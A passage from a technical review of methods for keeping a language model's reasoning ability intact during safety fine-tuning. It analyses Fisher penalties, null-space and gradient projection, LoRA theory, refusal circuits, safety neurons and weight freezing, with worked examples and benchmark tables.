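| −0.5, 0 | 4.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| +0.2, +0.3 | 7.26 | 0.794 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| +0.2, −0.3 | 5.94 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.36 |
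| +2, −3 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 |

The diagonal form gives the same estimate for the second and third rows. It underestimates the harm when the two weights push the output the same way, and it penalises a nearly harmless change when their effects cancel out. The underestimate grows with the number of weights. If 1,000 weights with equal effects all move together, the diagonal estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000. If they move at random and independently, the interactions cancel on average and the diagonal estimate is about right. But training changes many weights together to produce one effect, so it doesn't move them at random.

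Wang and colleagues measured the error in a model small enough for them to compute the whole matrix. It was a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, trained on handwritten digits. They estimated $F$ from 1,024 samples at each of nine noise levels and calculated

$$\frac{\lVert F-\hat F\rVert_F}{\lVert F\rVert_F},$$

where $\hat F$ is the approximation and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The error of the diagonal version was close to 1.0 at every noise level. Replacing $F$ with a matrix of zeros would also give an error of 1, so by this measure the diagonal captured almost nothing.

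That result may not carry over to language models. Wang and colleagues explain that when an image is mostly noise, a diffusion model does little more than copy its input, so the gradients from different samples all point along nearly the same line. The measure also weights all entries equally, and a matrix has far more entries off the diagonal than on it. Still, the result is a reason to check the diagonal approximation in a small language model before relying on it.

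The last row of the table shows a larger step, ten times as long as the one in the third row and in the same direction. Along this line the true loss grows with the fourth power of the distance, so the harm is 10,000 times as great, while the full Fisher estimate stays at zero. Keeping the whole matrix would not solve this problem, because $F$ describes the loss only near $\theta_0$. A developer could recompute $F$ during training, but if the weights had already lost some reasoning ability, the new matrix would protect the damaged model.

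The derivation also assumes that $\theta_0$ is a minimum of the reasoning loss. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers may not be at a minimum of the loss on solutions written by someone else. If it isn't, the gradient $g$ is not zero, and the term $g^\top\delta$, which the derivation leaves out, matters most for small changes.

A second reading of the penalty avoids this assumption. If $F$ is computed from the model's own answers, $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ is the leading term of the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities on the calibration problems. Elastic weight consolidation is therefore roughly a KL penalty on reasoning prompts, but the developer doesn't have to run those prompts again during training.

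This interpretation doesn't hold for the empirical Fisher, which uses the dataset's answers. In the two-weight network, the output is exactly right, so the gradient on the correct answer and the empirical Fisher are both zero, and the penalty would protect nothing. In a language model, the scores on well-learned problems would be low but not zero.

No choice of $F$ helps if the two tasks share no good solution near $\theta_0$. Wang and colleagues point out that elastic weight consolidation implicitly assumes such a solution exists. If none exists, $\lambda$ only sets the tradeoff between reasoning and safety.

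### Null-space projection

Niu and colleagues' method preserves a matrix's outputs on recorded inputs, the columns of $K$, by allowing only changes $\Delta$ with $\Delta K=0$. To enforce this during training, Niu and colleagues look for directions that none of the recorded inputs use. They compute the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$. If $u$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

$$0=u^\top KK^\top u=\lVert K^\top u\rVert^2,$$

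so every recorded input is at right angles to $u$. They put all such eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and form $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$, which satisfies $PK=0$. At each training step they replace the gradient $G$ with $GP$. Since $GPK=0$ at every step, the sum of all the steps also leaves $WK$ unchanged.

The Fisher penalty relies on a local approximation, but this argument doesn't, so it holds however far the weights move. It can also extend to the whole network. If the developer projects the updates to every trained matrix and freezes everything else, the first layer gives the same outputs on the recorded text, so the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on to the last layer. The model's output probabilities on that text would then stay exactly the same.

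Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step can't raise the safety loss. The overlap between the original and projected gradients is

$$\langle G,GP\rangle=\lVert G\hat U\rVert_F^2\ge 0.$$

However, if a matrix could learn refusal only through directions that the recorded inputs also use, the projection would remove the whole gradient and that matrix would learn nothing.

A small example shows how the protection depends on the inputs. Let

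$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $\Delta K$ is zero, although $\Delta$ contains a large change. If training changes earlier layers so that the input becomes $(0.9, 0.1)$, the output changes by $(0.5, 0)$. For an input of $(0,1)$, which the calibration set doesn't include, the output changes by $(5,0)$.

Exact projection in every layer would prevent the shift to $(0.9,0.1)$ on recorded text, but not on other text. Any input splits into a part inside the space spanned by the recorded inputs and a part $k_\perp$ outside it, and the change in the output is $\Delta k_\perp$. Niu and colleagues recorded inputs from 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, code and grade-school maths. A long solution to a competition problem, with checks and abandoned attempts, may well use directions that grade-school solutions don't. A developer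 could test this before safety training by measuring how much of the squared length of activations on harder problems falls outside the protected space.

Recording more text fills in the gaps but leaves less room for training. There are usually far more recorded tokens than input dimensions, and with real activations few if any eigenvalues are exactly zero. Niu and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue up to a threshold $\tau=5\times10^{-4}$ as zero. This replaces the exact guarantee with a bound,

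$$\lVert\Delta K\rVert_F^2\le\tau\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2.$$

If the squared entries of $\Delta$ sum to 1, for example, the squared changes in the outputs sum to at most 0.0005 over all the recorded tokens. That is small for a single matrix, but it slightly changes the next layer's inputs, and the bound doesn't cover the effect of that change. A higher threshold gives training more freedom but weakens the protection. In Niu and colleagues' tests, raising the threshold improved safety but reduced general ability, and recording more examples had the opposite effect.

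The optimiser can break the guarantee too. Niu and colleagues prove their result for plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Suppose the only recorded input is $(1,1,1)$ and one row of the projected gradient is $(2,-1,-1)$. Their dot product is zero, as the guarantee requires. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, which gives $(1,-1,-1)$, and the dot product with the recorded input becomes $-1$. Projecting Adam's final step instead of the gradient would restore the guarantee. Momentum alone preserves the guarantee, since an average of projected gradients still satisfies the condition.

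Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also violates the condition in principle. Niu and colleagues list a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. In the usual form of weight decay, those settings shrink the layer's outputs by about one part in 100 million per step, which is negligible.

### Gradient projection

Gradient projection preserves less than null-space projection. It keeps the reasoning loss from rising, averaged over a set of problems, and only for small steps. Let the gradient of the safety loss be $g_s=(-3,4)$ and that of the reasoning loss $g_r=(1,0)$. An ordinary step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_s=\eta(3,-4)$, which changes the reasoning loss by approximately

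$$-\eta\,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle=3\eta.$$

The loss rises, so the two gradients conflict. Subtracting from $g_s$ its component along $g_r$ gives

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r=(-3,4)+3\,(1,0)=(0,4).$$

A step along $-\tilde g_s$ leaves the reasoning loss unchanged to first order. The projection reduces the squared length of the safety gradient from 25 to 16, so the safety loss falls 64% as fast as it would have without it.

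In general, the share of the safety gradient that remains is $1-\cos^2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. All of it remains when the gradients are at right angles, and none remains when they are directly opposed. Sun and colleagues try to avoid severe conflicts by choosing, at each step, the reasoning examples whose gradients oppose the safety gradient least. This keeps more of the safety gradient but leaves out the problems on which the safety update is most likely to harm performance.

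Sun and colleagues derive their rule as the smallest correction to $g_s$ that keeps the update from raising the reasoning loss. If the gradients already agree, as with $g_s=(3,4)$, the rule leaves $g_s$ unchanged. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the shared component whether the gradients agree or conflict, so it would reduce $(3,4)$ to $(0,4)$ and give up a step that would have helped both tasks. Its method can protect several reference losses at once by removing the part of $g_s$ that lies in the span of their gradients. The paper proves that, among directions that leave all the reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected gradient lowers the safety loss fastest. It describes this result as local and limited to the chosen losses, with no guarantee for other abilities.

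For a whole training run, Sun and colleagues bound the safety tax by the second-order terms that the projection ignores:

$$T_r\le\frac{L}{2}\sum_t\eta_t^2\,\big\lVert\tilde g_{s,t}+\beta g_{r,t}\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $t$ numbers the training steps and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the reasoning score can change as the weights change. If every update direction has length 1, 100 steps at a learning rate $\eta$ give a bound of $50L\eta^2$. Twice as many steps at half the rate give $25L\eta^2$, although the weights can move just as far. Smaller steps are therefore safer, but without a value for $L$ the bound can't be converted into benchmark points.

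The term $\beta g_{r,t}$ means the model keeps training on reasoning problems during safety training. Part of the protection in this bound therefore comes from mixing in reasoning data, which would tend to preserve reasoning even without projection.

The bound also requires the true reasoning gradient, which a developer can only estimate from a batch of problems. Suppose the true gradient is $(1,0)$ but the batch gives $(0.8,0.6)$. The product with the safety gradient is

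$$(-3)(0.8)+(4)(0.6)=0,$$

so the method detects no conflict and leaves the update as it is. The reasoning loss still rises by $3\eta$. Larger batches reduce this error, and so does checking several groups of problems separately.

Gradient projection offers little protection near a minimum of the reasoning loss, where the gradient is close to zero. In the two-weight network at $w_1=2$ and $w_2=3$, the reasoning gradient is zero, so there is nothing to project out, yet lowering $w_1$ to 1.5 raises the loss by 1.125. The Fisher penalty predicts that increase exactly, but its derivation leaves out the gradient term that projection removes. Because the two methods address different terms of the same approximation, a developer could reasonably use both.

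The gradient also changes as the weights move, so a protected subspace goes out of date. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* recomputes it at regular intervals. In a test with DPO, accuracy on short factual questions was 1.5% when the subspace was never updated, about the same as without projection, and 3.35% when it was recomputed every five steps, which matched the original model. However, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was slightly higher without the updates. Null-space projection can keep the same $K$ throughout, because its condition doesn't depend on the current weights as long as the inputs stay the same.

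### Low-rank updates

All the methods described so far require the developer to locate something first. LoRA limits only the rank of the weight change, and it is less obvious why that should protect reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* offers an explanation based on a linear model with a single weight matrix $W$, in which one regression task represents reasoning and another represents safety.

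In each task, the input is a signal plus noise, $x=z+\xi$. The signal lies in a task-specific subspace $V$, and the noise is orthogonal to $V$. The correct output is $z^\top\Theta$, where the matrix $\Theta$ is the skill to be learned. Both tasks have the same label scale $C$, which is the average squared length of the correct output and also the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Training starts from $W=\Theta_{\text{base}}$, which solves the reasoning task perfectly, and uses only the safety task until the loss stops falling.

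The results depend on three assumptions. The first is that the signal subspaces of the two tasks are orthogonal. The second is that each task has some noise, but much less than the other task's signal. The third, which only the last theorem needs, limits how large the reasoning map can be compared with the weakest part of the safety map, so that LoRA uses its rank to learn safety before using any to cancel noise.

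*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* first proves that full fine-tuning learns the safety task perfectly but loses the reasoning task, with a reasoning loss of at least $C$. This happens because safety inputs contain a little noise along the directions that reasoning uses, and the reasoning map turns that noise into errors on the safety task. Full fine-tuning can remove those errors completely only by erasing the reasoning map.

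This conclusion depends heavily on training to convergence. In full fine-tuning, each step multiplies a weight's remaining error by $1-2\eta s^2$ along the safety signal and by $1-2\eta\sigma^2$ along the noise, where $s$ and $\sigma$ are the sizes of the signal and the noise. With $s=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, these factors are 0.8 and 0.998. After 20 steps, about 1% of the error along the safety signal remains, while 96% of the reasoning map survives. If the reasoning signal also has size 1, stopping there would give a loss of about 1% of $C$ on safety and, apart from the effect of noise, well under 1% on reasoning. In this model, stopping early would protect reasoning about as well as LoRA does. Safety fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes through the data, so the theorem may not explain the damage that fine-tuning does.

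The other two theorems concern LoRA, and they use a measure called intrinsic dimension:

$$\operatorname{intdim}(M)=\frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}.$$

The intrinsic dimension of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 2, 1 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of $6/4=1.5$, although its rank is 3. The measure is low if one direction dominates and high if many directions matter about equally.

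A rank-$r$ update can't learn a safety task that needs many more than $r$ directions. Its safety loss is at least

$$C\left(1-\frac{r}{\operatorname{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{ft}})}\right),$$

where $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the safety map. If that map had an intrinsic dimension of 10, a rank-1 update would leave at least 90% of the original error.

If the rank is at least as large as the rank $r_{\text{ft}}$ of the safety map, LoRA learns the safety task almost perfectly. It then uses any excess rank, $r-r_{\text{ft}}$, to cancel noise, and it does so by erasing the strongest directions of the reasoning map. The resulting loss on reasoning is at most

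$$C\cdot\frac{r-r_{\text{ft}}}{\operatorname{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})},$$

plus terms that vanish as the noise becomes small. The table gives this leading term as a percentage of $C$ for the three intrinsic dimensions in the paper's numerical experiments.

| Excess rank | Dimension 1.2 | Dimension 15.5 | Dimension 118.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| 3 | over 100% | 19% | 2.5% |
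| 10 | over 100% | 65% | 8.4% |

The experiments agree with the formula. No choice of rank brought both losses below 0.05 at dimension 1.2, but a narrow range of ranks did at 15.5, and a wide range did at 118.5. A skill spread over many directions therefore loses little when LoRA erases a few of them.

Applying this to language models requires assuming that safety needs few directions and reasoning needs many. The first assumption has some support, since a single activation direction can control refusal and rank-1 updates were enough in the paper's own training runs. The paper infers the second from the complexity of reasoning and doesn't measure it. It reports that full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model produced changes with an intrinsic dimension of about 40 to 100 in most layers. This shows that ordinary safety training uses far more directions than LoRA allows, but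 not that the additional directions caused the damage.

The paper also tested the theory's prediction that LoRA should work less well when the ability being preserved is simpler. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and performance on language-understanding tasks. This fits the prediction, but the model was also much smaller than the reasoning models and of a different type. The paper also assumes, without measuring it, that following instructions has a lower dimension. Training the same reasoning model and testing it on both simple and complex tasks would isolate the effect better.

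The assumption that the signal subspaces are orthogonal is the hardest to accept, because it rules out most of the conflict between reasoning and safety before training begins. Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations on maths problems and harmful prompts overlap more than chance would predict. To see why this matters in two dimensions, let the reasoning map be $W=(1,0)$, so that a reasoning input of $(1,0)$ gives the correct output of 1, and let safety inputs lie along $v=(0.6,0.8)$. The output for $v$ is then 0.6, and safety training has to lower it to −0.4.

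| Update to $W$ | Length of update | Output for $v$ | Output for reasoning input |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| $(-0.6,-0.8)$ | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| $(0,-1.25)$ | 1.25 | −0.4 | 1 |

Both updates have rank 1, and both teach the safety task perfectly. Gradient descent on safety examples finds the first, because the gradient always points along $v$. This is the smallest update that works, but it lowers the reasoning output by 60%. Null-space projection would find the second, since it allows only changes orthogonal to the reasoning input. If the safety inputs were orthogonal to the reasoning input, both methods would find the same update, and locating the reasoning subspace would add nothing. When the inputs overlap, a rank limit restricts how many directions training can change but not which ones, so training can still change those that reasoning uses.

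## Training experiments that freeze or select weights

One training experiment could largely settle whether locating reasoning-critical parameters helps. Researchers would locate the weights a large reasoning model depends on to reason, then freeze them while using DPO to train the model to refuse. They would compare the result with runs that freeze a random set of the same size, the least important weights, or nothing.

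Freezing any third of a model's weights limits how much training can change the model, and some reasoning may survive for that reason alone. The random set is needed to measure this effect. The researchers would need several random sets, each with the same number of weights from every matrix as the located set. The run that freezes the least important weights tests the ranking. If it preserves reasoning as well as freezing the most important weights does, the importance score doesn't show which weights to protect.

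All the runs would also have to end up equally safe before their maths scores could be compared, since freezing weights can slow the learning of refusals. Researchers could train each version until it gives harmful answers to, say, 5% of a set of harmful requests, then check that all versions refuse about as many harmless requests. They would need separate problems for locating the weights and for testing the model.

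No published study appears to have located reasoning-critical weights and then protected them during safety fine-tuning. The closest safety-training studies select which weights to update for safety and freeze the rest, but they don't identify which weights are critical to reasoning. The best tests of what to freeze come from outside safety training.

### Confining safety training to a refusal circuit

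Yu, Huang and colleagues introduced Safety Circuit Alignment in *SafeEvo* (October 2026). The method finds a small set of MLP weights that can produce refusals, called a refusal circuit, and lets safety training change only those weights. They tested it on Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, none of which is a large reasoning model.

To find the circuit, they give every row of the three MLP matrices a trainable number $q$ and leave the model's own weights fixed. (They call each row a neuron, although a row of the down matrix is one coordinate of the MLP's output.) A row belongs to the mask $m$ if $\sigma(q)>0.5$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the numbers to minimise

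$$L_{\text{SFT}}(m;\text{refusals})+L_{\text{SFT}}(1-m;\text{harmful answers})+0.05\sum_{\text{matrices}}\overline{\sigma(q)}.$$

The first term is low if the model can write refusals with every MLP row outside the mask switched off. The second is low if the model complies with harmful requests when only the rows in the mask are switched off. The last term adds up the average of $\sigma(q)$ in each matrix to keep the mask small. The researchers trained on 100 harmful requests for 50 steps, then kept the rows with the highest $q$, about 1% of the total or less.

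With every other MLP row switched off, the circuits refused all 50 harmful requests in a test. But the test contained no harmless requests, so a circuit that refuses everything would also have passed. A more informative test removed the circuit from the intact model, which raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) to between 88% and 91% on HarmBench in all three models. Removing an equally large random set of rows barely changed the rate in Llama and lowered it in Mistral, but raised it from 33% to 64% in Qwen.

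Independent searches for the circuit in the same model found versions that overlapped by only 26%, so the method finds one of several places where safety training could work.

Safety training then adds a masked low-rank update to each MLP matrix,

$$W'=W+\mathrm{diag}(m)\,BA,$$

which leaves every row outside the circuit unchanged. Attention stays frozen. The researchers used two training objectives, supervised fine-tuning on refusals and DPO on pairs of safe and harmful answers. They compared the circuit with equally many random rows and with ordinary LoRA, which also changes the attention weights. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, followed by accuracy on GSM8K, both in percent.

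| Model and training | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Random rows | Circuit rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 50.3 / 50.3 | 17.0 / 45.8 | 18.9 / 49.1 | 5.7 / 48.9 |
| Llama, DPO | 50.3 / 50.3 | 17.0 / 49.5 | 6.9 / 48.0 | 0.6 / 49.0 |
| Qwen, supervised | 34.0 / 83.1 | 0.6 / 80.5 | 20.8 / 84.1 | 6.9 / 83.2 |
| Qwen, DPO | 34.0 / 83.1 | 0.0 / 86.8 | 0.0 / 82.9 | 0.0 / 81.7 |
| Mistral, supervised | 39.6 / 33.4 | 0.6 / 30.6 | 9.4 / 31.0 | 2.5 / 32.7 |
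| Mistral, DPO | 39.6 / 33.4 | 16.4 / 34.8 | 37.7 / 34.1 | 7.6 / 33.5 |

The circuit gave clearly better safety results than random rows. Its attack success rate, averaged over four training runs per model, was 5.5% in Llama, 11.3% in Qwen and 5.4% in Mistral, compared with 20.3%, 19.8% and 12.6% for random rows. In Llama, the worst run with the circuit (8.8%) was safer than the best of 18 runs with random rows (11.3%).

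For mathematics, the circuit had no such advantage, and random rows scored higher in four of the six comparisons. After supervised training, GSM8K accuracy averaged 54.9% with the circuit, 54.7% with random rows and 52.3% with ordinary LoRA, compared with 55.6% before training. Both masks prevented most of the loss, and any small set of MLP rows may do so as long as attention stays frozen. After DPO, ordinary LoRA raised average accuracy to 57.0%, so there was no average loss to prevent.

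Most of these comparisons are between runs with different levels of safety. Stopping the circuit run earlier, when it was only as safe as the random run, might have preserved slightly more of its maths ability. But there was little to gain, because the run lost only 0.7 points on average in supervised training.

The three methods had equal HarmBench scores only in Qwen after DPO, where all three reached zero. Ordinary LoRA had the best maths score there, and random rows solved about 15 more of the 1,319 problems than the circuit, a difference that could easily be noise. However, ordinary LoRA refused 34.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 17.6% for the circuit and 8.0% for random rows. Despite the equal HarmBench scores, the attack success rate on XSTest's harmful prompts, which are worded much like the harmless ones, was 1.0% for ordinary LoRA and 36.0% for the circuit.

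Training a located set of parameters can also do much worse than training a random one. The researchers tested SN-Tune, an earlier method that trains neurons and attention weights selected for their response to harmful requests. In Llama, it reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the tuned model refused 86.4% of harmless prompts and lost 18.8 points on GSM8K, compared with a loss of 1.3 points when random rows were trained.

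### Safety neurons and redundant units

In the tests reported in *NeST*, SN-Tune instead raised the average attack success rate, from 44.5% in the untrained models to 50.4%. The two teams used different training data and attacks, so a result for one way of selecting neurons may not hold in another set-up.

The method in *NeST* selects neurons by how well they distinguish harmful requests from ordinary reasoning questions. It records each neuron's highest activation on each prompt and trains a linear classifier on these values in every layer. It keeps a neuron if its coefficient points towards "harmful" and is more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. Neurons that respond similarly across prompts form a cluster, and every neuron in a cluster receives the same update,

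$$w'_i=w_i+u_{c(i)},$$

where $w_i$ is one of the vectors that feed neuron $i$ and $c(i)$ is its cluster. If a layer had 60 selected neurons in three clusters and each neuron had 4,096 inputs, training would adjust about 12,000 numbers per matrix instead of 246,000.

The team trained ten text models on direct harmful requests and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusal. The average attack success rate fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for full fine-tuning and 7.6% for LoRA at rank 1. Average GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3%. Accuracy fell more on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions (74.0% to 69.1%), and on MMLU (60.9% to 57.2%).

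*NeST* reports maths scores only for the original models and for its own method, so it is unknown whether training only the selected neurons preserves maths ability better than full fine-tuning. Comparing their maths scores would have been fair because the two methods reached almost the same safety. The training data could also explain why maths scores fell so little. Half of the 20,000 examples were ordinary reasoning questions with helpful answers, and such examples may preserve reasoning whichever weights training changes.

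The published ablations vary the selection threshold and the clustering, but none trains randomly chosen neurons for comparison. A looser threshold, which admits more neurons, lowered the attack success rate to 0.5%, and a stricter one raised it to 3.7%. Giving each neuron its own update lowered it to 0.3%. Some of the method's success may therefore depend more on how much it can change the model than on which neurons it selects. The low refusal rate on harmless prompts (0.9%) is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those prompts were ordinary questions that don't sound dangerous and came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples.

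The most relevant experiment for reasoning models tested whether the selected neurons can be reused. The team found safety neurons in Qwen3-14B, then trained the same neurons in a version that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics. The attack success rate fell from 61.1% to 1.1%. Reasoning training came before safety training, as it does when the safety tax arises, but the published result covers only attacks and not the model's performance in maths.

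Another proposal is to train safety behavior into parts of the network that contribute little to other tasks. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, start from the premise that a model able to answer a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge. Safety training then mainly has to teach it when to refuse and a few standard ways to refuse, which should require few parameters.

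They score each neuron or attention channel by how much its activation varies on a dataset, multiplied by the squared length of its output vector. Let $I_S$ be a unit's score on safety data and $I_U$ its score on general tasks, which they call utility. They divide the units into four types:

- Redundant units have the lowest $I_S+I_U$.
- Safety-critical units have the highest $I_S-I_U$.
- Utility-critical units have the lowest $I_S-I_U$.
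- Complex units are all the others, which contribute to both.

The researchers determined the size of each group by removing units and measuring the damage. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of units were safety-critical, and removing them raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% while average accuracy on general tasks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. Another 13.3% were utility-critical, 14.8% were redundant, and the remaining 70.6% were complex. Freezing every unit that matters for general tasks, which includes the utility-critical and complex units, would freeze about 84% of the model and leave 16% for learning safety.

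Li and Kim tested whether such a small remainder is enough. In the original Llama-7B, which had no safety training, they trained only the 20% of units with the lowest importance (the redundant units) on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, and froze everything else. They doubled the number of passes through the data so that the final training loss was at least as low as in full fine-tuning. GSM8K accuracy was 9.2% before training, 8.8% after full fine-tuning and 13.4% after training only the redundant units. But MMLU rose by 5.6 points with full fine-tuning and by only 1.5 points when just the redundant units were trained.

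The difference on GSM8K is too large to be noise from the choice of problems, but it is weak evidence about the safety tax. Full fine-tuning had lowered the model's score by only 0.4 points, so there was almost no loss to avoid, and a score above the starting point shows learning rather than protection. The experiment also included no safety training and no comparison with a random 20% of the weights. Li and Kim argue that the result should carry over because safety training is a special case of general instruction training, but their hypothesis depends on important differences between the two.

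They did test freezing on the reverse problem, preserving safety while a model learns something else. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on Alpaca with no units frozen, a GPT-4 judge rated 16.1% of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests as highly harmful. Freezing the safety-critical units and the top 6% of complex units reduced this to 7.2%, and freezing all the complex units reduced it to 4.5%. The effect was much smaller in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the rate fell from 23.0% to 19.4% and 18.7%, respectively.

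Comparing Li and Kim's selection rule with a rival rule gives some idea of how much the choice of units mattered. With a similar number of frozen units and a different judge, 12.1% of HEx-PHI answers were harmful under Li and Kim's rule and 12.4% under the rival. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the figures were 1.7% and 3.5%. This is modest evidence that Li and Kim's selection is better, but without a randomly chosen set of frozen units for comparison, it does not show how much of the protection came from freezing alone.

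### Frozen weights and random masks

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, comes closest to the decisive comparison, although the training was unrelated to safety. He taught small language models 150 invented facts and measured how well they kept their scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. Every mask froze the same share of weights, nearly every model learned the facts equally well, and each result averages nine training runs. The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and a learning rate high enough to cause heavy forgetting. He froze all attention weights and 35.2% of the weights in each MLP matrix, and compared different rules for selecting those MLP weights.

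| Frozen weights | Accuracy on the weakest old test | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 57.7 | – |
| none | 26.3 | 98.8 |
| attention only | 35.6 | 99.0 |
| attention and random MLP weights | 42.6 | 99.4 |
| attention and top Wanda scores | 45.8 | 98.7 |
| attention and top drift-values | 50.2 | 99.0 |
| attention and top Fisher scores | 51.1 | 98.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the model's performance by 31.4 points, to near random guessing. Freezing attention recovered 9.3 points, and also freezing a random third of the MLP weights recovered another 7.0. Choosing that third by drift-value, Aguilar's own score, recovered 7.6 more, so the choice of weights contributed about as much as freezing a random third did.

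The results also show that the type of score matters. Changing the weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes output $i$ by $\delta x_j$, whatever the size of the weight. Drift-value therefore ignores the weight's size:

$$\pi_{ij}=r_i^2\;\overline{x_j^2},$$

where $\overline{x_j^2}$ is the average squared input and $r_i$ estimates how strongly output $i$ affects the next step of the computation. Wanda's score, the one MathNeuro uses, does count the weight's size, and it beat the random mask by only 3.2 points. Fisher scores did about as well as drift-value, but they need gradients. In a much longer run of 160 passes through the data, drift-value kept 4.3 points more than Fisher in one model, with no clear difference in three other settings.

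In language models with 40% of neurons frozen, Aguilar found no clear difference between selecting whole neurons by how much they contribute to a layer's output and selecting them at random. His experiment with a small image classifier suggests why. Freezing the neurons that contribute most protected the old task well only if he also cut the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones. With 70% frozen and the connections cut, his selection kept 57.3% accuracy on the old task, 5.2 points more than an existing selection rule. With the connections left in place, it kept less accuracy than a random selection. In a transformer, the residual stream carries changes into every frozen neuron, and cutting it would disable the model. Ranking neurons by the effect of removing them, as in ablation, may therefore be a poor guide to which ones to freeze.

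None of these experiments froze the lowest-scoring weights. Their tests don't require chain of thought, so a model could keep its scores while losing the ability to write a long proof. Learning 150 facts may also change different parts of a model than learning to refuse does.

### Choosing which layers to train

Protection can also work at the level of layers. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on maths one layer at a time. Training some layers improved maths more, while training others did more damage to common-sense reasoning. Their method therefore applies LoRA updates only to the layers most sensitive to the new task, as measured by each layer's average Fisher score. To avoid computing gradients, they estimate this sensitivity from how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream vector. The two measures ranked layers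 similarly: layers with higher Fisher scores tended to have outputs less similar to their inputs, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91.

The table shows average accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B after training on maths. Two of the methods add a penalty to LoRA training. One uses a uniform penalty, and the other uses elastic weight consolidation, which weights the penalty by Fisher scores.

| Method | Maths | Common sense |
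|---|---|---|
| before training | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| LoRA in all layers | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| LoRA with a uniform penalty | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| LoRA with a Fisher-weighted penalty | 65.2 | 50.9 |
| LoRA in selected layers | 66.9 | 58.1 |

Training only the selected layers prevented nearly all of the loss, and the model learned slightly more maths, so weaker learning does not explain the result. However, the table compares this only with training all layers, so part of the benefit could come from training fewer layers.

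Comparing the two penalties is a cleaner test of whether locating important weights helps. Both versions learned equally well, but the one with the Fisher-weighted penalty kept slightly less common sense than the one with the uniform penalty, so the importance scores had no visible benefit in this model. Whether Fisher weighting would do better in safety training is an open question, which researchers could answer by comparing the same two penalties at equal safety.

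Pang and colleagues' advice to train the most sensitive layers does not necessarily contradict Aguilar's advice to freeze the most sensitive weights. They measure sensitivity to the new task, while he uses ordinary English text to find the weights that the model's existing abilities rely on. He also freezes the same share of every MLP matrix, so his method never chooses between layers. The advice would conflict in practice if the same layers were sensitive to both refusals and maths. This is possible, because the layer scores for maths and code in the Llama models followed a similar pattern, high in the early layers, lower in the deeper ones and higher again at the end.

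### How large the effect might be

Aguilar's results can roughly guide the missing experiment. Across 15 combinations of model and training settings, selecting weights by drift-value instead of at random recovered between 20% and 46% of the loss that remained after he froze attention, with a fitted estimate of 32%. If the same held for safety training, the expected benefit would depend mostly on the size of the safety tax.

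Training on the STAR-1 refusals lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by 4.0 points and s1.1-7B's by 17.1. If locating the weights prevented 32% of these losses, it would save about 1.3 points in the first model and 5.5 in the second. These estimates are probably too high, because they apply the 32% to the whole loss rather than to the loss that remains after freezing attention.

If two trained versions disagree on a tenth of $n$ test problems, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$, or 1.4 points on MATH500's 500 problems. A gain of 5.5 points would be clear, but a gain of 1.3 points would need about 2,400 problems to reach two standard errors, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

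The experiment therefore needs a model and a training set that produce a large safety tax. DirectRefusal produces the largest, but some of that loss may come from the model skipping its thinking. Training s1.1-7B on STAR-1 looks like a better choice, because STAR-1's refusals contain reasoning and the loss is still large. Supervised training also seems a better starting point than DPO, which caused no average loss in maths in Yu and colleagues' tests with ordinary LoRA and so might leave nothing to protect.

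## Training experiments with low-rank and projected updates

Low-rank and projected updates can change almost any weight, but they restrict the combinations in which weights can change. LoRA is the simplest of these methods and does not involve identifying what reasoning depends on, so methods that add this step need to outperform LoRA to justify the extra work.

### LoRA on large reasoning models

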